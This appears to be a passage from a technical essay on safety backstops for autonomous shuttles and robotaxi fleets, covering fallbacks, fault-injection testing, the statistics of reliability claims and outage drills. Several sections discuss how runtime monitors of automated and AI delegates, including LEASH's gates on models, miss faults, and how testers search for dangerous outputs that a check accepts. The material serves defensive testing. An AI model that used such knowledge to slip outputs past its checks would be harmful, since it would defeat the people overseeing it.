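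A vehicle should also send its request early enough that, if no answer comes, it can still turn off or pull over before the junction instead of stopping in it. If an answer normally takes 10 seconds, the shuttle travels 139 metres at 50 km/h while it waits and then needs 32 metres to stop, so it would have to send the request about 170 metres before the junction. If it can't detect from that distance that the signal is dark, it can slow to 30 km/h first, which reduces the distance to 95 metres.

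#### Cap the requests

The capacity formula also gives how many vehicles a given staff can support. With 23 assistants, 30 seconds per request and a request from each vehicle every five minutes, the limit is 23 × 300 / 30 = 230 vehicles. To leave some margin, the operator might allow only 160 into the blackout area. Software should apply this limit as soon as the request rate rises, since a manager would probably act too late.

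Each vehicle should have only one open request at a time. If it sends a new one whenever a reply is slow, assistants waste time on old pictures and the queue gets longer. Vehicles can also share answers. When 20 cars reach the same dark signal within a few minutes, one confirmation that the signal is dead could serve them all. Because a mistake would then affect all 20 cars, they should share only facts that each car can check against its own camera images, and never a judgement that the junction is clear.

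A cap on vehicles' requests doesn't help a firefighter or passenger reach a person. In San Francisco, the emergency hotline backed up along with remote assistance, and in Wuhan, passengers couldn't get through. Emergency lines need their own staff who aren't moved to the vehicles' queue during a surge.

#### Coordinate the stopped vehicles

Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car that is still blocked by the one in front. The system should free the car at the front of each line first and give priority to cars that block an emergency route.

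Vehicles also need to avoid stopping in the same place. If ten shuttles choose the nearest lay-by and it has room for three, the other seven end up in the lane behind it. A central server could allocate the spaces, but that server may be the service that has failed. The operator should therefore store a list of stopping places on each shuttle, ordered so that few shuttles share a first choice.

The restart needs the same care. If 1,000 vehicles reconnect at once and each asks for permission to leave, answering them at 30 seconds per request takes more than eight hours of combined work by the assistants. Spreading the restart over 30 minutes would keep about 17 assistants busy, or fewer if most vehicles can leave without asking.

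San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with each fleet's size, and joint exercises to test them. This is reasonable because a procedure that works for 50 vehicles can fail for 1,000. Waymo acknowledges that it designed its confirmation requests for an earlier stage of deployment and had to adapt them to its present scale.

### Fallbacks for the shuttle

The shuttle needs more than one fallback for each loss of service, because whatever caused the loss may also have disabled the preferred fallback. The entries are illustrative.

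| What the shuttle loses | What it does | If it can't do that |
|---|---|---|
| Edge server, on an open stretch | Follows its lane at 15 km/h to the next place on its stored list and parks | Brakes in lane and turns on its hazard lights |
| Edge server, inside a junction | Clears the junction at 15 km/h if its own sensors show that the exit is free | Stops and alerts the control room and the emergency line |
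| Map service | Drives at no more than 30 km/h wherever roadworks are possible | Parks at the next stopping place |
| Remote assistant, with no answer after 30 seconds | Pulls over, if it hasn't already done so | Stays stopped, and staff come to move it |
| Its own obstacle detection | Brakes at once in its lane | Cuts the drive power and lets spring-applied brakes stop it |

Following a lane at 15 km/h takes more equipment than braking to a stop in it. The shuttle needs its own lane detection, a stored map and a detector that reliably finds obstacles several metres ahead. If the operator can't afford this equipment, the shuttle should keep off any road where being stopped in its lane for an hour would be dangerous.

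## Testing the backstop and keeping it effective

The shuttle may need some of its fallbacks only once in several years, so its engineers have to cause failures themselves to find out whether those fallbacks work. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), defines fault-injection testing as deliberately inserting faults, errors or failures to observe how the safety driver or the automated driving system responds.

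### Injecting each kind of failure

Each test needs three runs of the same scenario: one without the fault, one with the fault but no backstop, and one with both. The first run confirms that the scenario is normally safe. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) ran each simulated scenario 50 times without a fault and found no hazards, so it could attribute later hazards to the faults. The second run, in a simulator or on a closed track, shows whether the fault is dangerous without the backstop. Many faults aren't, and a safe third run with one of those isn't evidence that the backstop works.

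The table suggests tests for the shuttle.

| Failure | How to inject it | A variation that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Switch off the radio link | Stop the planning program but leave the program that confirms the connection running |
| Late answer | Hold messages back | Use delays just under the timeout, or several slow messages in a row |
| Outdated answer | Record valid messages and send them again later | Freeze a roadside camera while the server keeps sending new trajectories |
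| Corrupted or forged answer | Change a few bits, or sign with the wrong key | Send a valid message meant for another shuttle |
| Wrong-answer failure | Send a dangerous trajectory with a valid time, checksum and signature | Choose trajectories that only just pass the check |
| Overload | Send the service as many requests as the whole fleet would in a blackout | Overload the server, the assistants and the emergency line together |

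Standard Linux tools can delay or drop network messages. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used them to test remote lane keeping in simulation. In *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Network Disturbances for Remote Driving*, Trivedi and Warg (2023) disturbed the link between human drivers and a simulated car, and recorded crashes with a 50-millisecond delay and 5 per cent of messages lost. The earlier 5G study considered low-speed remote driving potentially safe with a longer video delay. Tolerable delays depend on the set-up, so engineers have to test their own systems.

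A delay test can become a test of missing data without anyone noticing. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that delays the sensor data reaching a driving computer. If the data arrives too late for the perception software to use, the bench counts it as missing. Testers should therefore record which messages the vehicle used, as well as the delay they set.

Tests of wrong-answer failures need plausible false values. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* only doubled or halved values, because the driving system might have recognised larger errors. *Synergistic Simplex* recorded a car's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the way, so the car drove as if its software had missed the obstacle. Both methods imitate accidental errors. To imitate an intruder, a tester who knows the design should search for dangerous trajectories that the check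 accepts.

The timing of an injected fault also affects how likely it is to cause a hazard. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), faults timed to match the driving situation caused hazards in 36 per cent of 3,678 cases, a larger share than faults injected at random times. Testers should therefore cut the shuttle's link as the shuttle enters a junction or begins to pass a cyclist, as well as on an open road.

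### A fallback that worked best against the strongest jamming

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together by exchanging radio messages. Ohlsson and Sharma (2024), in *Improving the resilience of a CACC controller against jamming attacks*, simulated 3,575 attacks on a platoon, varying the strength and timing of the radio noise. They ran the same attacks on the original controller and on versions with a fallback. The original controller had collisions in 1,475 runs (41 per cent), and the best fallback reduced this to 637 (18 per cent).

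The fallback prevented nearly all collisions when the noise exceeded 0.66 milliwatts, so most of the remaining ones happened under weaker noise. This is probably because weak noise destroys only some of the messages, so the fallback starts late or not at all. If Ohlsson and Sharma had tested only strong jamming, the fallback would have looked almost perfect. The shuttle's testers should therefore also try links that lose, for example, every second or third message.

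In *A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications*, Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson (2025) compared four platoon controllers under jamming. The most resilient controller relied heavily on on-board sensors, while the most vulnerable, which Ohlsson and Sharma had tried to improve, relied mainly on radio messages. The vehicles were most vulnerable while accelerating.

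The researchers chose the attacks in both studies, so the collision percentages don't predict how often real platoons would crash. The percentages are still useful for comparing designs under the same attacks.

### What to measure

Four measures describe how well a backstop works:

- The miss rate is the share of the delegate's dangerous outputs that the backstop lets through.
- The nuisance rate is the share of safe outputs that it rejects, or the number of unnecessary interventions per hour.
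- The time to detect runs from the start of the fault until the backstop rejects the output.
- The time to reach the fallback runs from that rejection until the machine is in the condition the fallback aims for, such as parked in a lay-by.

Testers should report the slowest times as well as the averages, and compare them with the time available before harm.

A good detector doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area, into simulated drives, with 108 drives for each of six methods. Without a monitor, 44 per cent of the drives still succeeded. The new monitor detected the problem in 59 per cent of drives and raised the success rate to 73 per cent. Three monitors that checked only for immediate driving dangers, such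 as collisions, detected none of these faults.

Thirty drives with the new monitor were unsuccessful. The fallback started in all 30 but wasn't enough, whereas detection was late or missing in only nine, so improving the fallback would probably help more than improving the detector. A team that measured only the miss rate would not discover this.

Tsai and Hariri measured nuisance interventions on drives without faults and found that the monitor wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The other averages for these drives are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests as few as six drives per setting, so the differences between settings may be due to chance.

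Two backstops that perform equally well in dangerous scenarios can perform differently in harmless ones. *Synergistic Simplex* compared two backstops that both prevented every collision when an obstacle stood in the car's lane. When the obstacle stood in the next lane and posed no danger, the car finished 1 of 10 runs with the older backstop and 7 of 10 with the newer one.

### How much a clean test shows

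If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is good once n is more than about 30. The table applies the exact formula to several of the studies described earlier.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Example |
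|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Each type of attack on MUFASA; an obstacle in the car's lane in *Synergistic Simplex* |
| 13 | 21% | Each model that caused no harm on LEASH's real robot arm |
| 276 | 1.1% | GPT-6 Astra with LEASH's gates in simulation |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | The q of 10⁻⁴ in the shuttle calculations |

The small studies show that their designs can work, but a backstop that misses one dangerous output in five could easily have produced the same clean results. Even these limits may be too optimistic for MUFASA, because Dehler and colleagues ran each set of ten scenarios on only two routes, so the trials were probably not fully independent. Testing a thousand slightly different versions of one junction would have the same problem.

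One miss raises the number of trials needed for a limit of 10⁻³ from 3,000 to about 4,700. If engineers change the backstop to fix the miss, they have a new design and should start counting trials again.

For a function that runs continuously, the limit on the hourly rate of dangerous failures is 3 divided by the number of test hours. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, the upper end of SIL 4, takes 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 600 years to log those hours.

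### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 explain why these numbers are hard to avoid. The first, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers three possible ways to show that a system is reliable enough for aircraft control.

The simplest test is to run the system until it fails. If the system is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

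The second is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. They calculated that the last bug to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

The third is to combine several less reliable programs and assume that they fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent programs would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has a 92 per cent chance of finding no joint failure. Testers could wrongly conclude that the programs are independent and underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of 1,000. The same problem arises if they assume that a delegate and its backstop fail independently.

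Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor can conclude from a test without failures. If she has no other information, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours will run for another t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, a tester would essentially have to have expected them before the test began.

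Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical. But in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warned that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the method for deciding if each result is correct can be trusted. The shuttle's team could simulate 30,000 pedestrians in a night, but if the simulated laser scanner never gets dirty, the test can't reveal misses caused by dirt.

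They also reject a single numerical limit for every system. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, the million-year test would shrink to 16 months if the system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. The shuttle's check on its remote assistant is closer to this case than the trajectory check is, since the trajectory check runs several times a second.

Some engineers conclude that probabilities are meaningless for design errors, and others that following good development practice is enough. IEC 61508 partly reflects both views. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable product, and that choosing between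 practices still requires some estimate of how often each leads to an accident. That seems right, provided the estimate includes an honest statement of its uncertainty.

### What proof, simplicity and operating records can add

A proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. But it may contain an error, and it applies to a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. For example, the proof that the shuttle can always stop in time assumes that it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

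Simplicity makes proofs easier and design errors less likely. It also makes it reasonable to claim that a program may be perfect, as when a complex channel is paired with a simple one. But a designer's impression that a program is simple is weak evidence. A record of many similar small programs would be stronger evidence, if the developers kept one.

Even a perfect record supports only a modest claim when it is short. If all n earlier products of the same method succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next will succeed is

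(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, this gives an 8 per cent chance of failure. Another weakness of operating hours is that they apply only to the same software in similar conditions. A year of driving on dry suburban roads provides little evidence about driving in a city centre in winter.

Operating records are more useful for testing the assumptions behind a proof. The shuttle can record its deceleration whenever it brakes hard, and the distance at which its detector first finds each parked car it passes. A few thousand such records could show, before anyone gets hurt, that an assumption fails in rain.

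For the shuttle, this suggests proving that the simple rule for rejecting trajectories is correct, testing the object detector statistically, and using operating data to check the assumptions of both. Combining evidence this way helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. If the gap remains, the operator has to slow the shuttle or keep it away from people, or public authorities have to decide openly whether to accept a higher risk.

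### How a backstop decays in service

#### The delegate changes

A clean record may no longer apply after the supplier updates the server. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and that testing can restore confidence only through another long period without failures. If the supplier updates the server every two weeks, the 100 shuttles run only about 19,000 hours on each version. Even if no dangerous failures occur, those hours support an upper limit of only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour (illustrative figures).

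Even if the backstop has a proven miss rate for every possible output, an update can change its nuisance rate. For example, a new planner that passes parked cars more closely may trigger the collision check more often.

Each message should therefore include the server's version number, and the shuttle should accept messages only from versions that have passed the operator's fault-injection tests. If the supplier won't provide version numbers, the operator can send the server the same recorded scenes every night and look for changes in its responses.

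#### Shared software removes independence

An update can also increase the overlap between the delegate's failures and the backstop's, even if it improves both. Suppose the server and the shuttle both replace their object detectors with the same more accurate model. Each makes fewer mistakes, but they make the same ones, so the beta factor rises.

Waiting for a joint failure is a poor way to discover what the backstop and the external service have in common, as Butler and Finelli's third case shows. At every release, the operator should compare lists of what each one uses, including models, training data, maps, software libraries and time signals.

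#### People switch it off

One nuisance stop in 56 hours of driving, as in the earlier example, may seem acceptable for a single shuttle, but with 100 shuttles each driving 14 hours a day, the control room would have to deal with 25 stops a day. Staff would soon want to loosen the check or switch it off.

The shuttle should be unable to start a trip if a check is off or its settings differ from the approved ones. Any change to those settings should need approval from people who aren't responsible for keeping the service running, after they repeat the tests for both misses and nuisance stops. The operator also has to fix the causes of nuisance stops, or the pressure to remove the check will continue.

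#### Nobody uses the fallback

A fallback that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and tests find and repair them every T hours, the fallback is out of order for an average share of about

λT / 2

of the time, as long as λT is small. With one hidden fault in 100,000 hours and one test a year, or every 5,000 operating hours, the share is 2.5 per cent. With a test every day, or every 14 operating hours, it is 0.007 per cent (illustrative figures).

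The shuttle can test its brakes and its reaction to a lost link each morning at the depot. These tests won't detect that builders have closed a lay-by on its stored list of stopping places, so the shuttle should also drive to each place on the list from time to time without help from the server.

### Outage drills and permits

Tests on single vehicles can't show what happens when a whole fleet needs help. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having problems. A drill can measure how long an operator takes to suspend service.

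According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (December 2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, to ensure that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman argued that regulators should require some proof that an operator could cope with an earthquake. Cummings wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure that backup is available in a catastrophic failure.

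The case for such permits is strong, because queues and recovery times can grow suddenly with fleet size. But fleet size alone is a crude measure, since 1,000 vehicles that can all pull over may cause less trouble than 100 that stop in their lanes. A permit could instead limit how many vehicles remain in live lanes 15 minutes after a total loss of service. The operator could then add vehicles only if it can show that the larger fleet would still meet this limit.

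A full-scale drill in daytime traffic could cause the very harm it is meant to prevent. The operator could instead cut the link to a small group of vehicles at night, then use the results to simulate the whole fleet. Separately, it could send a realistic surge of recorded requests to the assistants and have city staff call the emergency line during the surge. The drill should measure:

- how long the operator takes to notice the problem and suspend the service
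- how many vehicles are in live lanes after 5, 15 and 60 minutes
- how long emergency crews wait for an answer
- how long the service takes to restart without a second surge

Drills are better at finding faults than at estimating how often a fleet will fail. A drill may involve hundreds of vehicles, but because they all face the same event, the drill counts as one trial of the fleet's response. Four successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent.

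### A checklist for judging the work

An assessor can use these questions to review the whole design. The first four matter most, because testing can't make up for a hazard that nobody listed or a danger that the backstop can't detect.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the list of delegated functions cover every hazard? | A trace from each hazard to its outside inputs, including clocks, maps and settings |
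| Why does each function have a content check, or not have one? | A written reason covering severity, time, fallback, what the machine can observe, and evidence for the delegate |
| Can the backstop work without the delegate's help? | Tests that assume an intruder controls the delegate |
| Which dangerous outputs can the backstop not detect? | A list of them, with the speed limit or other measure that reduces the harm from each |
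| Is there enough time to detect a fault and react? | The slowest measured times at the highest speed and in the heaviest traffic |
| Did the team inject every kind of failure, including partial ones? | Results for the same scenarios with and without the backstop |
| Do the tests support the claimed miss rate? | The number of independent trials, the number of misses and the 95% limit |
| How often does the backstop intervene without need? | Results from fault-free driving, with an estimate of the harm each intervention causes |
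| What supports any claim that goes beyond the tests? | A proof, a list of its assumptions, and operating data that check them |
| What do the delegate and the backstop share? | Lists of components, models, data and time signals, compared at every release |
| What happens when the delegate changes? | Version checks, repeated tests, and stricter limits until the new version passes |
| When did each fallback last work? | Dated test records for each fallback and each stopping place |
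| What happens if the whole fleet loses a service? | Results from a recent drill, scaled to the present fleet size |
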